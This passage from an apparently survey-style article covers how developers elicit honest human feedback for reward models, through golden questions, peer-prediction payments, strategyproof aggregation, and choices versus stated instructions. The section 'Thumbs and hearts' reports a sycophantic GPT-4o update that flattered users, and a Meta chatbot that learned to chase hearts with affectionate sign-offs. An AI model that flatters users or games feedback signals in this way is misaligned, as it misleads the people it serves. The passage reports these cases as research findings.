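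Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show that a payment that rises steadily with measured quality does better. Its loss is proportional to 1/n, so the same increase in n from 20 to 80 would cut the loss by three quarters. But this kind of payment gives the company less control over how much care annotators take, according to the golden-questions paper.

### Golden questions have to be certain and hard to spot

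A golden question needs an answer that careful people agree on. If they split evenly, p is 0.5, and the formula gives 50% no matter how careful the annotator is. Golden questions also have to look like the others, or the annotator can read only those carefully and guess on the rest.

The researchers propose using a reward model to pick the pairs it predicts with the highest confidence, perhaps with experts checking the selection. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. But those pairs may also be the easiest, so an annotator who skims could get them right and still miss a hidden error in a harder comparison.

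In an experiment on the platform Prolific, 90 people each judged which of two replies was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the comparisons were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. The golden questions looked like ordinary comparisons for 45 people, while for the other 45 the same questions contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1".

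| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven: people who passed | People who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones slightly better, but the two gaps differ by only 4 points. With so few people and seven questions each, chance could easily produce that difference. The researchers also suggest that ordinary-looking questions influence how carefully people work. The experiment can't show this, because everyone was offered the bonus and the results compare only annotators who passed with annotators who failed.

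Unpaid users are harder to test. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them replies from two models of unequal quality and giving less weight to users whose choices don't reflect the difference.

### When there is no known answer

Golden questions reward annotators for matching an answer the company already has, but contested questions about values have no such answer. Suppose 60% of careful annotators think a chatbot should refuse a request and 40% think it should help. If the company makes refusal the golden answer, the 40% lose money by being honest. Checking annotators against an expert has the same problem, since a careful annotator may have different preferences from the expert.

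Liu and colleagues therefore propose checking annotators for self-consistency instead. This is fairer to people with unusual views, but a bonus for consistency could encourage shortcuts such as always picking the longer reply. No bonus can make annotators report views they don't have, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that annotators often have none on questions of value.

### Scoring answers against other people's

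Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other annotators' answers, so the company doesn't need its own answers to check theirs against. The simplest version pays two annotators whenever they agree. It works badly when an annotator expects to be in the minority, because she earns more by giving the answer she expects from others. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) warns that annotators can also collude. If everyone picks the reply on the left, they all receive the full payment without reading anything.

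Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment that removes the reward for such collusion. An annotator compares replies A and B. One colleague compares a third reply, C, with B, and another compares C with A. If the annotator prefers A to B, she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. Her payment for picking A is

$$2 \times \big(\mathbf{1}[C \text{ beats } B] - \mathbf{1}[C \text{ beats } A]\big)$$

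where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Picking B reverses the sign. For example, suppose A, C and B have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 1. C then beats B 62% of the time and beats A 38% of the time, so picking A pays 0.49 on average and picking B loses 0.49. If everyone guesses or always gives the same answer, the average payment is zero.

The proof that honesty pays best has several conditions:

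- **Preferences are consistent across replies.** If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C by an even larger majority.
- **Annotators resemble each other.** Who compares two replies makes no difference to the probability that each one wins.
- **Only the average payment matters to them.** The model leaves out the effort of reading and any wish to influence the AI system.
- **The other annotators are honest.** Everyone could also earn the full amount by reversing every answer, though this would take coordination.

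The requirement that annotators resemble each other is the most restrictive for questions about values. In the example, an annotator who prefers A loses 0.49 on average by answering honestly if both colleagues come from a group with the opposite preferences. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that the method may fail on polarised subjects such as politics.

They tested the payment on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women. They chose this group partly to avoid strong violations of the consistency condition. Over 75% of the women would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But nobody received these payments, so the test doesn't show whether people would understand the scheme or answer more honestly because of it.

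Annotators can also be paid for rankings. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give one point for each pair of replies that two annotators put in the same order and subtract one for each pair they order differently. Two rankings of four replies that differ on one of the six pairs score 5 − 1 = 4. Honesty is an annotator's best strategy if, for each pair, the other annotator is more likely to agree with her than to disagree, given everything she has noticed about the replies. Under this condition, honesty also gives her the best chance of reaching any given score, which matters if, say, the company rehires only annotators who score above a minimum.

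If everyone submitted the same fixed ranking, though, they would all get the maximum of 6. The researchers suggest shuffling and rephrasing the replies for each annotator so that people cannot agree on an order in advance. But shuffling would not stop annotators from all ranking the longest reply first, which they can easily identify. The proof rules this out by assuming that the replies differ only in annotators' impressions of their quality.

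Other work relaxes some of these conditions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) allows participants to start with different beliefs, but its guarantee requires a large pool of participants who represent the range of beliefs. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model effort and honesty together in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. They propose a peer-agreement scheme that they "hope to prove" has the properties they want.

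### Annotators who want to change the result

A crowd worker who will never use the chatbot has little reason to lie to influence its behavior. Users, employees or volunteers with a cause may care more about how the chatbot behaves than about a bonus, and they can sometimes bring its behavior closer to what they want by lying.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences because reward modelling implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's wins over the others. Suppose three annotators compare every pair of four replies. Two of them rank the replies B, A, C, D, and the third ranks them A, B, C, D. If all three are honest, B has 8 wins and A has 7. If the third annotator falsely ranks B last, B has 6 wins and A still has 7. The reward model then scores A highest, although two of the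 three annotators prefer B.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage such annotators can do and what it costs to stop them. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Their model makes these assumptions:

- There are k annotators, and each one's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a reply.
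- Each annotator judges a fixed set of comparisons, and honest choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- A dishonest annotator answers as if she had different weights.
- Annotators receive no payments and care only about how the trained system behaves.
- The developer wants to maximise the annotators' average reward.

One of their examples has two annotators and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, while reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. If both answer honestly, the method picks A and each gets a reward of 0.5. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the method picks B. Her reward rises to 0.75 and the other annotator's falls to zero.

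In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. The other annotators' honest answers don't offset her claim because they give that feature zero weight.

Preventing all such manipulation can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or 10% with ten annotators. Collecting more data does not raise this limit. They treat the method as a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter fails when everyone else wants the opposite, and a fixed pair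 of options fails when both are nearly worthless to everyone.

The bound describes the worst case. Annotators who mostly agree would lose little if the system followed just one of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship, which follows one annotator chosen at random, as its main example of a strategyproof rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives up strict strategyproofness and instead limits how much anyone can gain by misreporting.

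### Using the median

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues also only limits how much annotators can gain by answering untruthfully. It replaces the average with the median, which is harder to manipulate. Suppose three annotators want a chatbot's level of caution to be 2, 5 and 6. The average is 4.3, but the third annotator can raise it to 6 by reporting 11. The median is 5 whether she reports 6 or 11, and she can change it only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from what she wants.

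For a reward model with several features, the method works as follows.

1. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, from that person's choices.
2. It calculates a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. It takes the median across annotators for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. It chooses the behaviour with the best reward under the least favourable of these medians.

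The method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), where "pessimistic" refers to the caution in the last step. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. With k annotators, the shortfall in average reward has one part proportional to √(d/k), which shrinks as k grows, and another proportional to k√(d/n), which increases with k. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant. Both results also depend on how well the comparisons cover the system's possible behaviour.

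These guarantees would be hard to achieve for a chatbot. If d is 4,000, a plausible length for a language model's embedding, each annotator would have to make 400,000 comparisons to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1. The method also assumes the system can vary each feature independently, but a chatbot can't add detail to a reply without making it longer. And the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 60 of 100 annotators give a feature a weight of 0 and the rest give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.4 but the median is 0.

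Payments can also discourage manipulation. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging annotators for the harm their answers do to others. Suppose the other annotators together value reply B at $3 more than reply A. An annotator whose answer makes the system choose A pays $3. She gains if she values A at $5 more than B, but if she values it at only $2 more, exaggerating to get A would cost her a dollar. She therefore has no reason to lie, and the system chooses the reply with the higher total value. Unlike a bonus for accuracy, the charge makes her pay for the harm her choice does to others, but a company would have to collect money from people it normally pays.

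## Do AI systems learn more from what people do or from what they say?

A developer can watch what people choose when they have something at stake, instead of paying them to answer honestly. Economists call the preferences people describe "stated preferences" and the preferences implied by their choices "revealed preferences". In one paid experiment, an AI agent predicted people's decisions slightly better from their earlier choices than from instructions they had written. But behaviour also reflects impulses and habits that people may not endorse, and a reward model can learn those too.

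### Thirteen choices against a written instruction

Instructions tend to leave things out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with a very long layover, which the traveller didn't think to rule out.

To see whether choices convey more, they ran an online experiment with gambles.

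1. Participants chose between two gambles 13 times.
2. They wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices and had to spend at least a minute on this step.
3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their choices or their instruction.
4. They made 13 new choices between similar gambles.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang left out six whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted in text, which an AI might have written. The table shows the results for the other 267.

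| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The lead of 3 percentage points is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question per person. Claude could already predict most choices without knowing anything about the person (first row). The instruction added about 6 points to that, and the choices added about 9.

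Two choices were enough to match the instruction if they came from hard questions, or from questions designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices were not enough, because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way and the answers provide little information about the individual.

Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's 13 choices. In this model, the value of winning x dollars and the probability of choosing gamble A over gamble B are

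$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]\big)$$

where EU is the average of u over a gamble's outcomes and ρ measures how much the person dislikes risk. With ρ = 0.5, for example, a sure $4 has a value of 4 and a 50% chance of $10 has a value of 3.2, so with β = 1 the person takes the sure money 70% of the time. The model predicted 75% of the new choices, about as many as Claude did. It is much like a Bradley–Terry reward model for one person, which suggests that the information was in the choices and didn't depend on a language model to interpret them.

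### Why the written instructions did worse

The instructions that Claude wrote predicted people's choices about as well as the choices themselves did, so text can convey the information. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own averaged 239. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words.

Another possibility is that people don't know their own preferences well enough to describe them. Claude's instructions summarised the participants' behaviour and may have included patterns they had never noticed. The result also depends on who writes the instructions. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it got 71% right, no better than with people's own instructions.

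Choices had a larger advantage over written instructions for people whose preferences departed from standard theory. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but reverse that preference when both probabilities are divided by four, choosing a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller one. Standard theory predicts the same preference in both questions. For people who showed none of the four reversals that the questions could detect, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with instructions and 2.6 points with choices. Such preferences may be harder to explain in writing, although some of the reversals were probably mistakes.

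### Do people know which works better for them?

The agent given the choices was more accurate for 46% of people, the agent given the instruction for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Ellis and Huang interpret this as substantial variation between people, but 13 questions are too few to establish that. The agents disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. If, for every person, the agent given the choices had been right in 57% of these disagreements, which matches its average lead, chance alone would have produced a split of about 49%, 29% and 22%.

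People were also poor at picking the better agent. Leaving out ties, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but those expectations were often wrong. People who relied on their instruction expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who relied on their choices were right to expect them to do better, but greatly overestimated by how much.

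Luck limited how well anyone could do here. Someone who knew that choices usually work better, and so always picked them, would have been right only 62% of the time.

### Both the choices and the words had stakes

A careless instruction could cost people money, just as a careless choice could, so the experiment compares choices with words rather than real choices with hypothetical ones. The researchers based the bonus on one of four sets of decisions, drawn at random: the predictions from the person's choices, those from the instruction, those from whichever of the two the person had picked, or the person's own new choices. People knew that their first 13 choices affected the bonus only through the agent, so these choices were more like examples for an assistant than everyday behaviour.

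The test may favour choices, since it measures how well each input predicts more choices of the same kind. If someone writes "avoid unnecessary risks" and then gambles, the instruction counts as a failure, even if the person stands by it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference can be unclear when impatience or a wish to look good makes their words differ from their actions.

The gambles were also small, and people earned $12 on average, including $5 for taking part. They saw summary statistics for each gamble, but chatbot replies have no such statistics. Claude read the choices or the instruction in its prompt, and no one trained a reward model on these data.

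### Thumbs and hearts

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Although a thumbs-up is a rating, users give it while using the chatbot for their own purposes, so it is closer to everyday behaviour than an annotator's judgement.

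Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Its account is an early assessment, and changes to the chatbot's memory and more recent training data may also have contributed to the problem. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

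An experiment at Meta isolates the effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's reply, which users did for about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how much weight was placed on predicted hearts, with the weights for helpfulness and safety held fixed. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them.

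But the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Too much training on hearts also led the chatbot to add phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with hearts.

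### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have relied on behaviour for longer. Twitter's main feed ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from this feed for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

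| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Users want tweets like these | 0.06 standard deviations higher |
| Users want political tweets like these | 0.18 lower |
| Anger in the tweets | 0.47 higher |
| Hostility towards political opponents | 0.24 higher |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed, which suggests that they prefer it. But when asked, users report only a slight preference for it overall and like its political tweets less.

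Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted had a drawback too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but mostly because it removed tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a feed built from a larger pool might be different.

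Platforms may be able to show people less toxic content without reducing their enjoyment. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Impulse, habit and what was on offer

A choice can fail to show what someone wants even when they bear all its consequences, as when they spend an hour scrolling through a feed and later regret it.

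Behavior can misrepresent people's preferences because they sometimes act on impulse or out of habit. People often click before they have thought, so clicks partly measure what catches attention. This complicates methods such as ResponseRank, which treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. Similarly, if someone ends every chat with a heart, the heart is little evidence of what they thought of the particular reply that received it.

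Choices also depend on which options are available. Suppose a feed contains eight angry posts and two calm ones, and a user's reward is 1 higher for a calm post than for an angry one. With β = 1, the choice formula predicts that 60% of her clicks will still go to angry posts, because there are four times as many of them. An algorithm that only counts clicks will treat this as a preference for angry posts and show her more of them. With nine angry posts and one calm one, the angry posts' share of her clicks rises to 77%, which the algorithm will wrongly treat as more evidence of that preference.

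A developer who records which options were available can correct for this, since the formula includes the other options. But no correction can reveal what a user thinks of posts she never sees. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil tweets from political opponents, which may have been rare among the tweets they collected.

### How preference training changes predictions of people

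Annotators reward replies they approve of, but people don't always act in ways they approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether this affects how well language models predict people's behavior. They compared 120 base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned versions of the same models, usually trained further on example replies and human preferences.

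The main test used 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price. The researchers gave each model the game so far and read off the probability it assigned to each possible decision, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did counted as better.

| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
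|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two-player games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Two-player games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between gambles | 28 | 62 |

In the four kinds of repeated game, base models won 213 comparisons and aligned models won 22. Aligned models did better on gambles and in games played only once. They also won more comparisons in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and the seller game, before the players had any history with each other.

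Shapira and colleagues attribute this to people bluffing, retaliating and returning favours as a game goes on. Annotators would not approve of some of this behaviour. In games played once, people stay closer to the textbook solution, and so do the predictions of aligned models. If the further training had simply made models worse at prediction, the aligned versions should have done worse in every type of game.

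The study doesn't show that preference data caused the change, because the aligned models had also learned from example replies. It also doesn't show that AI systems learn more from behaviour than from words, because base models learn from text and nobody in the study trained a model on people's paid choices.

The ratio also reflects only the number of wins, not their size. The researchers excluded more than half of the 480 possible comparisons in the repeated games, mostly because a model gave too little probability to valid answers or because neither model predicted people well. Qwen models accounted for 97 of the remaining 235. Still, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families and kept a lead of about 5 to 1 when both models received the same prompt format. All the models were open-weight, and the people were playing against language models.

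The difference matters when researchers use aligned models as stand-ins for people.

### Training on choices that nobody made

Another approach derives the training data from economic theory. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. As the second player, GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people, and hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs.

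The researchers then trained two versions of GPT-4o, one to be selfish and one to be moral. A plan x says whether to cooperate when moving first, after the other player cooperates and after the other player defects. It is a full response profile, and its value is

$$U(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, \hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

where π(x, ŷ) is the expected number of points if the other player behaves like the average person in an earlier experiment, and π(x, x) is the number if the other player follows the same plan. The weight κ is 0 for the selfish agent and 0.5 for the moral one.

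In one example, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. Each player is equally likely to move first.

| Plan | Expected points (selfish value) | Points if both follow it | Moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when first, always defect when second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate when first, repay cooperation when second | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

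The selfish agent should choose the first plan and the moral agent the second. For each agent, the researchers calculated the best plan for 400 sets of payoffs, added step-by-step reasoning and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the answers.

The training partly worked. As second player, the selfish agent never repaid cooperation, while the moral agent did so 89% of the time. But in an ultimatum game, both agents almost always refused the most unequal offer, even though accepting it would have given them 15 points instead of 10. A selfish agent should accept that offer, and Lu and colleagues write that a moral agent of this kind would accept any offer. The training data came only from the prisoner's dilemma, so the intended preferences did not fully carry over to the ultimatum game.

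In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, three of the researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, propose using this method to regulate AI. Evaluators would measure an AI system's preferences in games, developers would retrain it on examples from a chosen formula, and independent auditors would test the result in new situations. Companies that also disclosed information about their reward models would get some legal protection if the system later caused harm. The measurements may need to become more stable first. GPT-4o's dislike of having less than the other player is 0.18 in the proposal, close to the human figure of 0.16, but 0.04 in the February 2026 paper.

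The 400 synthetic examples show what follows from a formula, not what people want, and somebody still has to choose that formula. A developer could instead estimate the formula from choices people make for real money. The earlier experiment that supplied the average behaviour did this for 112 people and estimated κ at 0.10, much closer to the selfish agent's value than to the moral agent's.

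## How can answers of different forms be combined, and which should be collected?

A developer can train one reward model on single choices, rankings, ratings and response profiles together. Each form needs its own rule for how people answer and its own noise parameter, because people may be less consistent in one form than in another. But a noise parameter cannot correct for a form that biases answers in one direction. To find such biases, the developer has to ask some of the same questions in more than one form, and some with real stakes.

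### One reward function for every form

Let D_m be the answers of form m, for instance all the rankings. The joint log-likelihood adds up the log-probability of every answer:

$$\log L = \sum_m \sum_{i \in D_m} \log P_m(\text{answer}_i \mid r, \beta_m)$$

All forms of answer share the same reward function r, but each has its own choice rule P_m and noise parameter β_m. For single choices, P_m is the Bradley–Terry model. For rankings, it is the Plackett–Luce model with every reward multiplied by β_m, and for full response profiles, it is a product of Bradley–Terry terms.

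Ratings need a rule of their own. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, assume that each grade covers a range of rewards, with cut-offs ψ between the ranges. With a noise parameter added, the probability of grade k is

$$P(k) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\psi_k - r]\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\psi_{k-1} - r]\big)$$

Suppose an annotator uses three grades, with cut-offs at −1 and 1, and β = 1. The annotator gives a reply with a reward of 0.5 the top grade 38% of the time. A stricter annotator with cut-offs at 0 and 2 gives it the top grade 18% of the time. If the two annotators rate some of the same replies, the developer can estimate separate cut-offs for each, so that the second annotator's strictness doesn't lower the estimated rewards of the replies they grade.

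With only one form of answer, a developer can set β to 1, because β can't be estimated separately from the scale of the rewards. With several forms, the ratios between their β values determine how much each answer counts. Suppose the rewards of A and B differ by 1, and each is equally likely to be the better option before any answers are collected. Two single choices then favour A and three profile answers favour B. Each answer shifts the log-odds by its own β. If β is 1 for single choices and 0.4 for profiles, the total is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the probability that A is better is 69%. If the developer assumes that β is 1 for both, the total is −1 and the probability falls to 27%.

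The joint likelihood assumes that all the forms of answer measure the same rewards. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and choices often favour different replies, which is a reason to check this assumption. A developer can fit one reward function to all the forms together, then a separate one to each form, and see whether the separate functions predict new answers much better.

### Estimating the noise in each form

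Before 2022, researchers usually gave every form the same β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each form. They used a game in which a player crosses a grid of coloured squares and each colour has its own reward. A reward model had to learn these rewards from three kinds of feedback: comparisons of two paths, demonstrations (the person steers the player) and stops (the person chooses where a path should end).

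To estimate β, the researchers told people what each colour was worth and asked them to give feedback based on those rewards. This left β as the only unknown in the choice formula, so they picked the value that made the feedback most probable. In the simulations, they used four practice reward functions with five questions each, then learned a new reward function from five more answers.

When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β led to much better behaviour than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true value. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because a high β lets a single mistake nearly rule out the right answer. In the example with A and B, if A is better but the person picks B by mistake, a model with β = 1 still gives A a 27% chance of being better, while a model with β = 5 gives it 0.7%.

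Seven people then played the game, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, with slippery controls and six moves a second. Fitting β improved what the reward model learned from demonstrations but made no clear difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was largest when an algorithm chose which kind of feedback to ask for. With β set to 1 for everything, the algorithm overestimated how informative demonstrations would be and underestimated how informative comparisons would be. With only seven people, the size of these gains is uncertain.

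Developers cannot easily copy the practice stage for a chatbot, because the true rewards of its replies are unknown. They could ask annotators to judge some replies by a simple rule, such as counting factual errors, but people may be more consistent when applying a rule than when stating a preference. Asking the same questions in two forms avoids this problem, because developers can then estimate the ratio between the two β values without knowing the rewards.

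### Does combining forms help?

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten robot and driving tasks. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of a path, and two kinds of judgement about groups of similar situations. Other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons got worse faster than those learned from descriptions of groups.

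Averaging the predictions of all six reward models worked as well as the best single model in one running task, but no better than a typical one in a walking task. The simulation may have favoured the descriptions, because each one contained the average true reward of a group of situations. It also used about 10,000 examples of every kind of feedback, regardless of how long a person would take to supply them.

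Baur and colleagues criticise this kind of averaging because separately trained reward models can have different scales. Their method learns one reward function from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops, with a separate likelihood for each, much as in the formula above. They report that it outperforms reward models trained on a single kind of feedback. But they also simulated the feedback, and simulated people use the same rewards for every form of answer, so these studies cannot show whether combining forms works when the form changes what people prefer.

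For chatbots, the closest evidence is HelpSteer2-Preference, where training on ratings and then on choices gave a small gain that could be chance.

### Noise or bias?

Suppose 92% of people accept an offer in a single choice and 72% accept it in a profile, roughly the rates in Chen and Schonger's online ultimatum game. The log-odds of accepting, log(p/(1−p)), are 2.4 for single choices and 0.9 for profiles. There are two simple explanations:

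- **Noise.** People have the same preferences but answer profiles less consistently. The β for profiles is then 0.9/2.4 ≈ 0.4 times the β for single choices.
- **Bias.** People are equally consistent, but something about profiles makes them more inclined to refuse. This shifts the log-odds by 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5.

Both fit the two acceptance rates exactly, but they predict different answers to other offers.

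| Accept in a single choice | Accept in a profile, if noise | Accept in a profile, if bias |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 72% | 72% |
| 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 25% | 40% | 7% |

The predictions differ most where people are nearly indifferent. If the difference is noise, the majority answer is the same in both forms, and a reward model needs only a lower β for profiles. If it is bias, an offer that 75% of people accept in a single choice is refused by most in a profile, and lowering β would not correct this.

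To tell them apart, a researcher needs offers that people accept at different rates, each asked in both forms. The researcher can then fit a straight line:

$$\text{log-odds in profile} = a + b \times \text{log-odds in single choice}$$

Here a is the bias and b is the ratio of the β values. One offer cannot determine both, since a = −0.8 and b = 0.7 would fit the example about as well. Two offers determine a and b, and a third lets a researcher check whether a straight line fits. An offer that half of people accept is especially useful. With about 35 people answering in each form, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 18%.

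For chatbot replies, a constant shift towards "A" would mean only that people favour the reply on the left. The bias has to depend on a quality of the replies, such as caution. If x measures caution, the choice rule for form m becomes

$$P_m(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_m\,[\,r(A) - r(B) + b_m\,(x_A - x_B)\,]\big)$$

where b_m is how much form m exaggerates the value of caution. The developer has to set b_m to zero for one form, because the answers show only how the forms differ. Which form to trust is a separate decision, which depends on whether the developer wants to predict behaviour or learn what people endorse.

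Collecting more answers reduces noise but not bias. When both options are equally likely to be chosen, the standard error of a log-odds estimate falls to 0.5 after 16 choices. If the form of the answer shifts the log-odds by 0.5, bias causes most of the error beyond that point.

Fitting β can sometimes make up for bias. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the simulated people cared too much about immediate rewards and about the best moment of a path. With β set to 1, the resulting behaviour lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random moves. It lost 11% with a fitted β and 5% with an exact model of the biases. But when the simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen, fitting β didn't help.

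### Correcting hypothetical answers with real ones

Economists often have many hypothetical answers and few real ones, because surveys cost less than real purchases. John Fox, Jason Shogren and colleagues set out one way to combine them in *CVM-X* (1998). They surveyed people about what they would pay for a food product, then invited some of them to bid real money in an auction. They used the relationship between the survey answers and the bids to correct the answers of people who had only taken the survey.

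In its simplest form, the corrected average is the hypothetical average plus the average difference in the smaller group:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{h}_{\text{everyone}} + \overline{(\text{real} - h)}_{\text{small group}}$$

Suppose 1,000 people say they would pay $13.50 for a mug on average. A hundred of them also bid real money, and bid $3.50 less than they had said, so the corrected average is $10. If the stated amounts have a standard deviation of $8, the differences have one of $5 and the two are unrelated, the standard error is

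$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{1000} + \frac{5^2}{100}} \approx \$0.56$$

An estimate from the 100 real bids alone would have a standard error of $0.94. The survey therefore helps even though its answers are biased, as long as people who say they would pay more also tend to bid more.

To combine real and hypothetical choices, economists usually estimate one model from both. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa (1990) did this in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, allowing the noise to differ between what travellers did and what they said they would do. Researchers often use both kinds of data to estimate trade-offs, such as how much money an hour is worth, but use only the real choices to estimate how popular each option is overall. This makes sense if hypothetical answers are better at showing trade-offs than total demand, as Haghani and colleagues found.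 It fails if hypothetical stakes distort the trade-offs, so researchers should test whether both data sets give the same ones.

A correction that works for one good may also not work for another. In *Calibration of the difference between actual and hypothetical valuations in a field experiment*, John List and Jason Shogren (1998) compared hypothetical and real bids for sports cards and found that the right correction depended on the good and the setting. Similarly, a developer's correction for how much annotators overvalue caution in medical replies may not work for legal ones.

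### Which questions are worth the time?

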